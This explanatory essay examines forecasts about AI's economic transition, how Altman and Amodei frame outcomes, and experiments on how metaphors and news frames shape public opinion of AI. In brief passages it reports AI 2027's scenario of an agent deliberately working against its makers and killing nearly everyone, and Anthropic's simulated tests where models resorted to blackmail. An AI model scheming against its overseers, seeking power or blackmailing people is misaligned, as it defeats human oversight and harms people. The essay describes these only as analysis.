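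Allen's account implies that the gains reach workers without anyone intending it, as long as owners keep investing, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson's implies that each generation has to win its share and could fail to. The history of the transistor gives some support to the second view. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman compared AI with the transistor, whose value "sort of diffused throughout all of society". It diffused partly because the American government had sued the telephone monopoly AT&T, whose laboratory invented the device. To settle the case, AT&T agreed in 1956 to license its existing patents to most American firms without royalties.

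Both explanations depend on employers needing workers. More machinery raises wages only if employers need people to run it, and a strike works only if the owner loses something when workers stay home.

### Whether people stay economically necessary

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains why earlier machines helped workers and why AI may not. A machine that does part of a job makes the person who does the rest more productive. If machines do 90% of the work, a worker can concentrate on the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. More generally, if machines do a fraction *s* of the work, each worker's output grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). This factor reaches a hundred at 99%, but the formula no longer applies at 100%, because no part of the job is left for a person to do.

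When machines took over most farm work, workers moved into other jobs. Amodei notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage today. Factories could employ former farmhands because the machines there still needed people to run them. Amodei argues that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans" and would therefore also be good at the new jobs that displaced workers might otherwise take.

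This would make the historical record misleading. Productivity and wages can rise together for two centuries while machines do a growing share of the work, and that record would not show what happens when the human share reaches zero. A forecaster who looked only at the trend would grow more confident the longer it lasted, and so would be most confident just before it broke.

Amodei gives other reasons to expect AI to be different, and some weaken the optimistic argument more than others. One is speed, but he accepts that speed alone would make the interval more painful without stopping employment from recovering, so an optimist can grant it and still expect a good ending. Another is that developers find out where a model fails, collect examples and train the next model on them. A widget machine that needed someone to load it might go on needing that for decades, and people could earn a living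 loading it. If AI developers close most such gaps within months, as Amodei says they do, fewer people will have time to build a career filling one.

If AI capacity is scarce, people could still have paid work, just as the surgeon's limited time leaves work for the secretary. Amodei accepts the principle but thinks it fails in practice if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, because dealing with a person has its own costs. For example, if an AI could do an hour of bookkeeping for a penny, even a minute of a manager's time spent explaining the job to a human bookkeeper would cost the firm more than having the AI do the work.

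Nobody has yet observed an economy in which this happens. Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing many workers, though he expected it to displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, although he says his sister found Claude's bedside manner better than her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organizations to change slowly, have much stronger grounds for relying on the historical record, because they think AI is like earlier technologies.

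The labour market recovered after the tractor because the tractor could do so little. Optimists who expect AI to do nearly everything also expect a similar recovery, but the more capable they expect AI to be, the less useful the tractor is as a precedent. They need some other reason to expect that people will share in the wealth.

One such reason is that people have votes. Amodei worries about this too, because he thinks democracy depends on the economy needing most of the population. Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, since their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, saves its oil revenue in a public fund. Equatorial Guinea has earned a great deal from oil since the 1990s, but most of its people have remained poor under a president who took power in 1979. If the comparison holds, people who want to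 share in the income from AI should have strong institutions in place before most of the money arrives.

### What the word "transition" implies

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as optimistic that humans will "navigate this transition". A transition leads from one state to another, so the word makes it natural to think that the later state can already be described, that things will settle once people reach it, and that any problems on the way are temporary. Two scholars who did not work on AI have shown how such an expectation can mislead experts for years.

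Thomas Carothers worked on programmes that promoted democracy abroad. In *The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), he criticized the assumption that any country moving away from dictatorship was moving towards democracy. Officials expected a political opening, then a breakthrough with elections, then a period in which democracy took root. Of the nearly 100 countries described as in transition, he judged that probably fewer than 20 were clearly on the way to becoming well-functioning democracies.

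Most of the other countries had settled into what Carothers called a grey zone. In some, parties took turns in office and accomplished little, while in others one group held elections and never lost them. Aid officials could keep calling this a stage in the transition to democracy, because a temporary setback looks much like a stable system that isn't democratic. Carothers proposed that they ask what was happening politically in a country instead of how its democratic transition was going.

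The same confusion could easily arise with AI. Suppose that in 2035 output is high and a fifth of adults have been out of work for six years. Someone who believes in a hard interval will say that the interval isn't over, and could say so again in 2045. The belief can be proved wrong only if it includes a date and a measure, such as median income in 2040, and very few transition stories include either.

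Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, a French historian of science and technology, doubts whether some famous transitions took place. In *More and More and More* (2024), he argues that each new source of energy was added to the old ones and often increased the demand for them, whereas schoolbooks often describe an age of wood, then of coal, then of oil. Coal mines, for example, needed timber to hold up their roofs, and by the early twentieth century Britain was using more wood for pit props than it had burned as fuel in the mid-eighteenth. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year.

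Critics can fairly answer that Fressoz relies on the past much as the optimists do. Energy use kept accumulating while few governments were trying to stop it, and some countries have since given up a fuel on purpose. Britain, for example, closed its last coal-fired power station in September 2024. But on this account, the change happened because people chose a goal and passed laws to reach it, not by itself.

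If AI follows the pattern Fressoz describes, it will add to human work for a long time before it replaces much of it. There are signs of this in programming, where Chen and Stratton found that coding agents left human reviewers with longer reviews and more to correct. Life after the transition would then look more like the present with many more machines than like a new age of leisure.

It is also unclear what state the AI transition is supposed to end in. Altman writes in "The Gentle Singularity" that technological progress "will keep accelerating". If so, each upheaval would lead to a faster one, and things would never settle down. His subsistence farmer could look at a modern office after the change that produced it had more or less finished, but people in an accelerating world would still be in the middle of theirs.

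### How company leaders write about the outcome

Altman and Amodei have each published two long essays on where AI is taking the world. In some passages they argue that the transition will end well, in others they say this depends on certain conditions, and in others they assume it.

Optimists make their strongest case about health. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei argues that AI could cure most diseases because more and better thinking would greatly speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from major discoveries, such as new ways of editing genes or imaging cells, that are made about once a year. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems,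 for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes.

Readers can check and dispute these claims. Amodei himself lists things that would slow AI down, including how long cells take to grow and how long clinical trials last. The argument might still fail, for example if the remaining discoveries depend more on large, slow experiments than on clever people. But his reason for expecting a good outcome doesn't rely on how past technologies turned out.

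Amodei is more cautious about who would benefit. He describes annual growth of 20% in developing countries as a "dream scenario" that will not happen by default. At that rate, he writes, sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years. His starting figure of about $2,000 would grow to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's level would take close to the full decade.

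Amodei makes no such promise about peace and democracy. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour them as it will favour health, because it can help both sides in a conflict, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". He is much more hopeful in the essay's last pages, where he writes that simple intuitions about fairness lead eventually to the rule of law and democracy, that humanity was already headed there, and that AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly". A reader who remembers only the ending will assume that AI favours democracy, an assumption Amodei rejected a few pages earlier.

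The two men's views on work have diverged. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman predicted that most jobs would change slowly, and wrote that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He hedged the timing far more than the outcome. Morris's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (2024) reports that he called it "possible" that superintelligence would arrive within that time. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes his line "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." The word "remaining" suggests that few problems are left.

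Altman supported his confidence by saying that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, admires Altman's essay but points out that the lamplighter already lived around unimaginable prosperity and had no access to it. His impression of the present would also depend on where he landed, and he might not be impressed if he arrived in a war zone.

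Nine months later, in "The Gentle Singularity", Altman appealed briefly to history, writing that "If history is any guide, we will figure out new things to do". He added that people would take up new tools quickly and called job change after the Industrial Revolution "a good recent example". That example doesn't fit quick adjustment well, since British workers waited about sixty years for their wages to catch up on Allen's figures, and several decades on more optimistic estimates.

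Amodei also used history as reassurance in October 2024. He expected AI to eventually become so cheap and effective that people might have little to contribute to the economy, but he pointed out that civilization had "successfully navigated" the shifts from hunting to farming, farming to feudalism, and feudalism to industry. Civilization did survive all three, but skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and serfs might not have called the shift to feudalism a success. Amodei found these precedents less comforting by January 2026, when he wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that people may have recovered from earlier shocks only because each one affected a small part of what humans can do.

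Both men do attach conditions. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports Altman's 2024 warning that if computing power stayed scarce, people might fight wars over it and AI might become a tool for the rich. He proposed more energy and cheaper chips, which OpenAI needs in order to grow. In 2025 he wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)" people could theoretically have anything else. He mentioned good governance only in parentheses, though it has been rarer in history than abundant energy.

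Near the end of the same essay, Altman sets out a path in two steps. The first is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Researchers haven't solved the alignment problem, so the first step is a large condition, although a reader could easily mistake it for a routine task.

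Ars Technica went too far in reading the thesis of Altman's essay as AI being "all upside", since Altman also writes that "some things will go really wrong". The phrase is a fairer description of the essay's tone. Even the sympathetic newsletter fasterplease observed, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, that Altman is hardly disinterested and that his persuasion begins with the essay's title.

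"The Adolescence of Technology" is the most conditional of the four essays. Amodei describes five groups of risks, from AI systems with hostile goals to mass unemployment, and concludes that people can overcome these risks if they act "decisively and carefully". He thinks that the odds are good and that a much better world lies "on the other side". His title is more reassuring than his text, because adolescents normally become adults without anyone arranging it, while Amodei says that humanity could end in "slavery and destruction".

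Amodei takes the image of technological adolescence from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilization how it survived that stage. Only civilizations that survived could answer her. The same problem applies to Amodei's closing hope that humanity tends to find the strength it needs at the last minute. People looking back from the present will always find that humanity came through, and societies that didn't find the strength in time left few descendants to write about it.

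### Stories that end badly

Many people, including some who work on AI, reject the assumption that the transition will end well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2026) reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, that without a slowdown there is a strong chance everyone could die in the immediate future. The article replies that new technology can benefit everyone, and asks why so many people would use AI if it didn't help them. Widespread use is decent evidence that AI is useful to its users today, but it isn't evidence about what a later and much more powerful system might do, which was Coxon's concern.

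In *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, Messer (2026) warns that everyone who tells the extinction story "is selling you something", then promises "the most magical age in human history". A reader who took the warning seriously would have to apply it to the promise too.

*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about AI, has both kinds of ending. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned with its makers' wishes, Agent-3 as misaligned but not working against them, and Agent-4 as deliberately working against them.

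The story then splits into two endings, depending on what the company does when it finds evidence against Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the people in charge keep using Agent-4 because they are afraid of falling behind China. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals, and by 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems that people can monitor more easily, and the world becomes rich and peaceful. Even then, a small committee of executives and officials has enormous power.

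*AI 2027* is unusual among transition stories because it has two endings, and the outcome depends on a decision that readers can picture someone making. But it presents only one decision between two futures, and a reader could conclude that anything short of extinction counts as success.

Some pessimists worry about harms from AI other than extinction. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all". The journalist Kelsey Piper considers a future in which nobody dies and output grows a hundredfold or more, and complains that even this world contains "not all that much that most of us can look forward to" (quoted in Hanania 2026, *Humans Were Never in Control*). Hanania finds the complaint annoying and accuses such critics of demanding the impossible. But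 Piper's complaint exposes a gap in the optimistic argument. Optimists normally measure "better off" by income, health and years of life, and people could gain on all three and still miss having something useful to do.

Predictions of a bad ending can rest on assumptions too. Zvi's reply to Altman, that the default is for things not to be fine, needs an argument as much as Altman's optimism does. Amodei accuses some pessimists of treating a vague argument about incentives as though it were a proof. In that argument, AI systems learn to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He takes seriously a weaker version, in which AI systems develop strange behaviour for many reasons and some of that behaviour could be dangerous in a very capable system. On this view, people don't need to know exactly how the harm would happen to be worried about it.

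Gloomy visions of the future are not new either. The Milken Institute has complained that novels and films about the future are "almost exclusively dystopian", although the quality of life has been rising for generations. If stories alone determined what people expect, it would be hard to explain why executives and investors are so hopeful. They may have seen the same films as everyone else but expect a better outcome because their interests are different.

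The American public's expectations of AI are closer to the film-makers' than to the executives'. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In it, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years, 42% expected a negative one, and 32% expected the good and the bad to balance. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* reports a survey from February 2026. In that survey, 16% expected a positive effect on society over the next twenty years, 40% a negative one and 31% an equal mixture, while 13% were unsure.

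If most Americans believed in a hard interval followed by better times, one might expect them to be more optimistic about the longer period, but the results for the two periods are almost identical. This comparison is not conclusive, because the two surveys asked different questions and someone could expect the hard interval to last more than twenty years. Still, there is no sign in these results that the public shares the assumption that the transition ends well.

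People were less pessimistic about their own lives. Pew found that 23% expected AI to affect them personally for the better and 31% for the worse, a gap of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 points for society. Opinion also varied widely by subject. In the Annenberg survey, 19% expected AI to be good for the economy, 17% for mental health and well-being, and 57% for medical research. Amodei's case for a good outcome is also most detailed on medical research.

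## What metaphors and news frames do to opinion about AI

In Pew and Annenberg surveys, more Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it, but the surveys don't show why. People may have read alarming news, watched films about killer robots, lost work to a chatbot or come to distrust the companies. Writers on AI often assume that language explains much of this. Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" believe such wording leads the public to overestimate what AI can do, and campaigners pay for research into which words will win support for regulation. Both groups are relying on a framing effect, a difference in opinion caused by the frame alone.

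### How a frame could change a belief

Readers use their memories to fill in much of what a text leaves out, and the setting of a story changes which memories they use. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research from several disciplines, gives the example of a woman who orders a burger, sends it back because it is overcooked and later leaves in a hurry. If she is in a restaurant, readers assume she saw a menu and may suspect she left without paying. If she is at a friend's barbecue, they imagine no menu or bill and may think she was embarrassed.

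Altman's metaphors of an event horizon and a takeoff could work in the same way, because readers fill in the details from what they know about black holes and aircraft.

Literal wording can do this too. In 2020 *The Economist* wrote on Twitter that Americans liked their postal service "despite billions in losses". A reader replied that a service costs money rather than loses it, and that nobody says the military loses $750 billion a year. Both words fit the same accounts, but "lose" suggests a failing business, while "cost" suggests something worth paying for. A government's spending on data centres could likewise be called an investment or a subsidy.

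Frames can also change which values people apply, how they feel, and what they guess about the speaker. In one experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, conservatives objected less to an environmental policy when its wording led them to think a fellow conservative had proposed it. Such clues are common in talk about AI. When a writer calls language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models repeat patterns without understanding them, informed readers know the writer's side of the argument before seeing any evidence.

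Responding to a frame can be rational. In another experiment, people who knew little about basketball valued a player more highly if told he "made 60%" of his free throws than if told he "missed 40%". Fans rated him the same either way, because they knew that 60% is a poor record. The others had no standard to judge by, so they took the wording as a hint. Most people have no such standard for AI. If a company reports that its model answered 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, few readers know whether that is impressive or dangerous, so the company's wording may be their best clue.

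### How a survey experiment isolates the effect

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask them all the same questions. If respondents chose their own articles, those who picked gloomy ones about AI might have been gloomy already. With random assignment, the groups should start out with about the same opinions, so a later difference between them must come from the texts or from chance.

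Suppose 500 people read one text and 500 read another. Afterwards, 52% of the first group and 46% of the second support a ban on some use of AI. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is also about 6 points, so chance alone could account for it. Many framing effects are smaller, and an experiment with a hundred people in each group will usually miss them.

The texts also have to differ in only one respect. If one article calls AI a runaway train and also reports a fatal accident that the other omits, researchers can't tell whether the metaphor or the accident changed readers' minds. They also need a third group that reads a neutral text. Without it, they can't tell whether a gap in support between two frames arose because the hopeful frame raised support, the fearful frame lowered it, or both.

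### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and public policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as influencing their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

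The difference was almost as large in a second experiment in which only one word changed, with 71% choosing enforcement after "beast" and 54% after "virus". To test whether having the word in mind was enough to produce this difference, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked other participants to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor, and the difference disappeared.

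The position of the metaphor also mattered. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" readers and 22% of the "virus" readers chose to look further into the police or prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, not a reliable difference. A metaphor apparently has to come early enough to affect how readers interpret the rest of the text. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported later experiments that found an effect even when people compared a list of solutions and chose the best.

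Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* reports four experiments by Gerard Steen and two colleagues, who added a group that read "crime is a problem". They also wrote a version of the text without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have kept the beast or the virus in readers' minds. In two experiments they asked people about policy both before and after the reading. They found no effect of metaphor in any experiment. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever word they saw.

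The first three of these experiments could have missed a small effect, because they had only about a 28% chance of detecting one. Steen and colleagues calculated that an 80% chance required at least 967 participants, and their fourth experiment, which was large enough, also found no effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion about crime had shifted, so researchers had to check again which solutions people associated with beasts and which with viruses. After they updated this classification, they found the effect in Steen's data as well. They had a point, because some answers are hard to classify, such as neighbourhood watch schemes, which their 2013 experiments counted as enforcement although someone could support them to bring neighbours together. But researchers who reclassify answers after seeing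 the results have more chances to find an effect that isn't real.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and reported a successful replication. Their result was statistically significant only because they tested for a difference in the predicted direction alone. They also left out the answers of about a quarter of participants, who had proposed enforcement and reform equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant, so "inconclusive" would be a fairer description than "successful".

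A single study can't settle how much metaphors matter, so researchers combine studies in meta-analyses. The table gives average effects from several meta-analyses that Flusberg and colleagues review. The last column converts each average into the percentage of people who read the frame who would score above the comparison group's average, assuming opinions follow a bell curve. If a frame had no effect, this would be 50%.

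| Comparison | Average effect | Readers above the other group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor or literal wording, studies up to 2002 | r = 0.07 | 56% |
| Metaphor or literal wording, 2001 to 2015 | r = 0.09 | 57% |
| Metaphor or literal wording in politics | d = 0.11 | 54% |
| Stories, effect on attitudes | r = 0.19 | 65% |
| Risky choices described as gains or losses | d = 0.52 | 70% |

The last row includes a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. 72% of participants preferred a programme to a gamble when told it would certainly save 200 people, but only 22% preferred it when told that 400 would certainly die. Metaphors rarely have such large effects. They also seem to change what people believe about a political subject (d = 0.29) more than whether they approve of it (d = 0.10).

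Even these averages may be too high, because journals prefer to publish positive results. Correcting for this reduced the average effect from 0.50 to 0.22 in one meta-analysis of framing in moral decisions. Strong opinions also weaken framing effects. In several versions of the crime experiment, the metaphor influenced Democrats and independents, but Republicans favoured enforcement whichever metaphor they read. Vivid language can backfire, as when a message about a "plague" of immigrants made readers more favourable to immigration.

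### Words that make AI sound human

This record suggests that a change of wording would have little effect on opinion about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the wording that critics complain about most, which describes AI as though it were a person. Between January and May 2026 they surveyed 900 Americans on a paid survey site and kept the responses of the 815 who passed a reading test.

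Participants in the four main groups read seven or eight pages of excerpts from real articles, either about large language models or about the systems that companies such as Netflix and Amazon use to recommend films and products. Each text had a human-like version and a plain one. In the human-like text on language models, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", whereas in the plain text nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues also changed who was acting. Recommendation systems influence what people buy in the human-like version, but in the plain version companies use the systems to influence people.

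Participants answered questions before and after reading. The estimated effect of the wording was

(after − before, human-like text) − (after − before, plain text).

This calculation removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as boredom or the experience of answering questions about AI for half an hour.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people held responsible for harm, whether they feared losing control of AI, whether they expected it to replace doctors and teachers, and how they rated its effect on society. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, there was weak evidence of an effect on that last outcome, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

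The two groups ranked developers, users and AI systems in much the same way when assigning responsibility. This is the most surprising result, because people who read the plain text about recommendation systems read repeatedly that companies were using the technology, and one might have expected them to blame companies more when something goes wrong. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

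A fifth group of 97 people read about the dangers of AI. Their text combined an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report of simulated tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards these readers thought AI was worse for society than they had before. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, which means that the answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinion had changed as if it had not. The group's opinion almost certainly changed, but a Bayes factor doesn't measure by how much.

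The test of this text was weaker than the test of wording, because Hou and colleagues only compared the readers' answers before and after they read it. The readers also expressed less confidence afterwards that testing can make AI safe, but the questions had changed. For example, they first said how far testing could eliminate flaws, and later how far it could prevent unexpected outcomes. Someone could reasonably give a lower answer to the second question without having changed their mind. The question about society stayed the same, so that result is more convincing, although some readers may have guessed what the researchers expected.

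After reading the text about dangers, people gave inconclusive answers about losing control of AI, even though the text described systems that might seek power. Their expectations about work hardly changed, and neither did their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm. They seem to have taken in the general message that AI is dangerous without revising everything else they thought about it.

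Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, once before reading and once after. Those who had read about the dangers used more language that treats AI as a person the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.7 is weak by the usual rule of thumb. If the result holds up, it suggests that critics may have cause and effect partly reversed, with people talking about AI as a person because they have come to see it as a threat.

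### The metaphors people choose themselves

A much larger study seems at first to contradict this experiment. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had nearly 13,000 Americans complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024. After removing unusable answers, they sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into 20 main types. People compared AI to a tool, a brain, a friend, a library, a thief and a god, among other things.

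Cheng and colleagues used language models to rate how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. These ratings and the types of metaphor together accounted for 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 18% in how willing they were to use it. By comparison, the older of the two general estimates for metaphors in experiments, a correlation of 0.07, corresponds to about half of one per cent of variation.

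People may mostly choose metaphors that fit opinions they already hold, which would help explain the large gap. Someone who thinks AI companies stole artists' work will call AI a thief and also say they don't trust it. The metaphor then reflects the opinion but didn't cause it. Cheng and colleagues asked for the metaphor and the opinion in the same survey, so they could not tell how much each influenced the other.

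Differences between groups also make it unlikely that human-like metaphors simply cause trust in AI, even though they were among the best predictors of it. Older people were more likely than younger people to use these metaphors and also trusted AI more, which fits a causal account. But women used them more than men did, although women tend to trust AI less. Something other than the metaphors must explain at least part of how these groups differ in trust.

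Over the period of the study, the metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer. Chatbots were spreading quickly at the time, and many participants probably began using one. Someone who has spent a year getting polite answers from ChatGPT may call AI a friendly assistant because of that experience, regardless of how journalists describe AI.

### Telling people what AI is

Communications researchers have also tried to change how people understand AI by explaining it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners who want the public to pay more attention to bias in AI and to support regulation. It begins with "mindsets", the institute's term for assumptions people rely on without noticing.

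One of these mindsets is that technology exists to make life easier, so its purpose is "fundamentally good". People who think this way tend to treat harm as an exception and blame whoever misused the tool, and the FrameWorks Institute argues that they underestimate the need to regulate the industry. This mindset is close to the good-outcome assumption, but it is a belief about what technology is for, and people can hold it without expecting things to turn out well. In a competing mindset, AI is opposed to human beings and will take their jobs and make them lazy. FrameWorks found that the same person can hold both mindsets, which may be why a public that likes technology in general can be so gloomy about AI.

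According to FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 8,255 people took part in the research. Most of them, 7,867, were in three survey experiments run between July 2022 and March 2023, years before the report was published. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so many participants had probably never used a chatbot. Each participant in the experiments either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions.

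FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and explaining that people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results. In the survey experiments, people who read about this human involvement were less likely to think that AI can function without humans. Those who read an explanation of AI in terms of the data that goes in and the results that come out were less likely to think AI is unbiased.

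Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In a pilot survey of 250 people, FrameWorks Institute found that reading any of five similar definitions improved understanding of AI. But one of the statements used to measure understanding, that AI is designed to search for patterns in data, was nearly the same as the definitions, so participants could have scored better by remembering a sentence they had just read. Only 21% said their understanding had changed.

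The main experiments compared each message with no message, which makes it hard to judge the effect of the metaphors. FrameWorks had developed several metaphors, including AI as an amplifier that turns up the volume of society's biases. The amplifier text also includes the plain statement that AI can amplify bias. If its readers became more worried about bias than people who had read nothing, that statement alone might explain the difference.

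FrameWorks also suggests adding that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and focus groups, some participants had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. The sentence seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as something people control. That suits campaigners who consider such fears a distraction from bias. People who fear catastrophe would object that the reassurance is mistaken, because a system could pursue a harmful goal effectively without being conscious.

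The FrameWorks definition and the plain texts that Hou and colleagues used both avoid making AI sound human. Hou and colleagues removed suggestive verbs and left readers to notice the difference. FrameWorks told people directly that AI is not conscious, and people unsurprisingly respond more to a direct statement than to missing verbs.

### Messages about progress and danger

News stories usually differ in the whole case they present, including examples, arguments and conclusion, rather than in a single word. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of such frames, using a nationally representative survey of Americans. People who read a frame about "social progress" supported AI more than those who read one about "Pandora's box", the jar in Greek myth that released evils nobody could put back.

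Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the accompanying text. This suggests that the red-eyed robots newspapers use to illustrate articles about AI don't frighten readers on their own, but editors can't assume the pictures are harmless next to a frightening article.

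The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 many people thought of AI as Siri and had little reason to hold firm opinions about it. Many have since used AI at work or argued about it at home, and framing effects tend to shrink as opinions become firmer. "Pandora's box" also implies that the harm can't be undone. People who believe that have a good reason to be cautious, so the result is closer to the effect of an argument than to that of the word "beast".

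The most frightening message isn't necessarily the best way to get people to act on their opinions. In a 2025 test of messages on 1,063 people, the risk of human extinction mobilized them least. One possible reason is that some people find extinction hard to believe. Another is that some believe it but conclude that nothing they do would help. Campaigners would need better evidence for the first group and a practical proposal for the second.

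The result doesn't conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that a text about dangers made people think worse of AI. Someone can become more pessimistic after reading about a catastrophe and still not write to a politician. Hou and colleagues' text also described many dangers besides extinction, including false information online and models that blackmail people, which readers may have found easier to imagine.

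When Menon and Zhang gave people different dates for the arrival of human-level AI, the earlier dates barely changed their views on policy, even though an earlier arrival would leave governments far less time to prepare. Respondents may have doubted the forecasts, or they may have thought that a good policy is good whenever AI arrives. Someone who wants the government to retrain workers who lose their jobs has no obvious reason to change their mind because the job losses will come in 2028 rather than 2040.

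Timing can still matter in politics. Voters may support a policy just as strongly when the date is distant but care much more about it when the date is close, and a question about support would not measure that difference. Officials also have to decide what to do first, and a date can matter a great deal to that decision.

Few experiments have tested messages about AI on legislators. In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with a think tank to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. The researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on the links, and found that stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did.

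The expert information drew no fewer clicks than the anecdotes, which gives some reason to doubt that politicians respond only to anecdotes. But a click shows only that a legislator, or perhaps an assistant, was interested enough to open something, not whether anyone changed their mind or their vote. The experiment's great advantage is that its participants were going through their ordinary email, whereas people in paid surveys have to read what the researchers give them.

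### One reading and years of repetition

Almost all of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of a single reading. People hear about AI for years, from many sources, and the effect of that repetition could be much larger or smaller than these experiments suggest. Flusberg and colleagues report that some framing effects fade quickly while others last several weeks, and that nobody has systematically studied how long the different kinds last.

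How long an effect lasts can matter more than how large it is at first. Suppose that someone reads one article a week with the same frame, that each article shifts their opinion by an amount *e*, and that a fraction *k* of any shift survives until the following week. Over time the total shift approaches

*e* + *ek* + *ek*² + ... = *e* ÷ (1 − *k*).

Suppose *e* is 0.11 standard deviations, the average effect of metaphors in politics. If half the effect remains after each week, the total levels off at 0.22, which is still small. If 90% remains, the total levels off at 1.1, enough to move an average person above about 86% of the original population. An experiment that measured only the effect of the first reading would give the same result in both cases.

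The sum is valid only if every article pushes opinion in the same direction and the tenth has as much effect as the first, and neither is likely. A reader who sees AI called a miracle in one article and a menace in another may end up with the same opinion as before. Phrases also have less effect as they become familiar. Few people now picture a burning building, for example, when they read about a computer's firewall.

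Repetition could also strengthen a frame. In the crime experiments, people who had read a description of crime as a beast were more likely to look for information about police and prisons. If they do the same outside the experiments, they will find more facts that fit the metaphor and become more convinced by it. Someone who thinks of AI as a race between the United States and China might read mostly about Chinese models and American chips, and become more certain that it is a race.

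Past exposure also makes the results on human-like wording harder to interpret. By 2026 the participants had been reading for years that AI thinks, learns and hallucinates, and most had probably met chatbots that refer to themselves as "I". Seven or eight more pages of such language might add nothing, and the same number without it could hardly undo the earlier exposure, which could still have shaped their opinions. Hou and colleagues have good evidence that editing one article's verbs won't change its readers' opinions of AI, but the effect of a decade of such verbs remains unknown.

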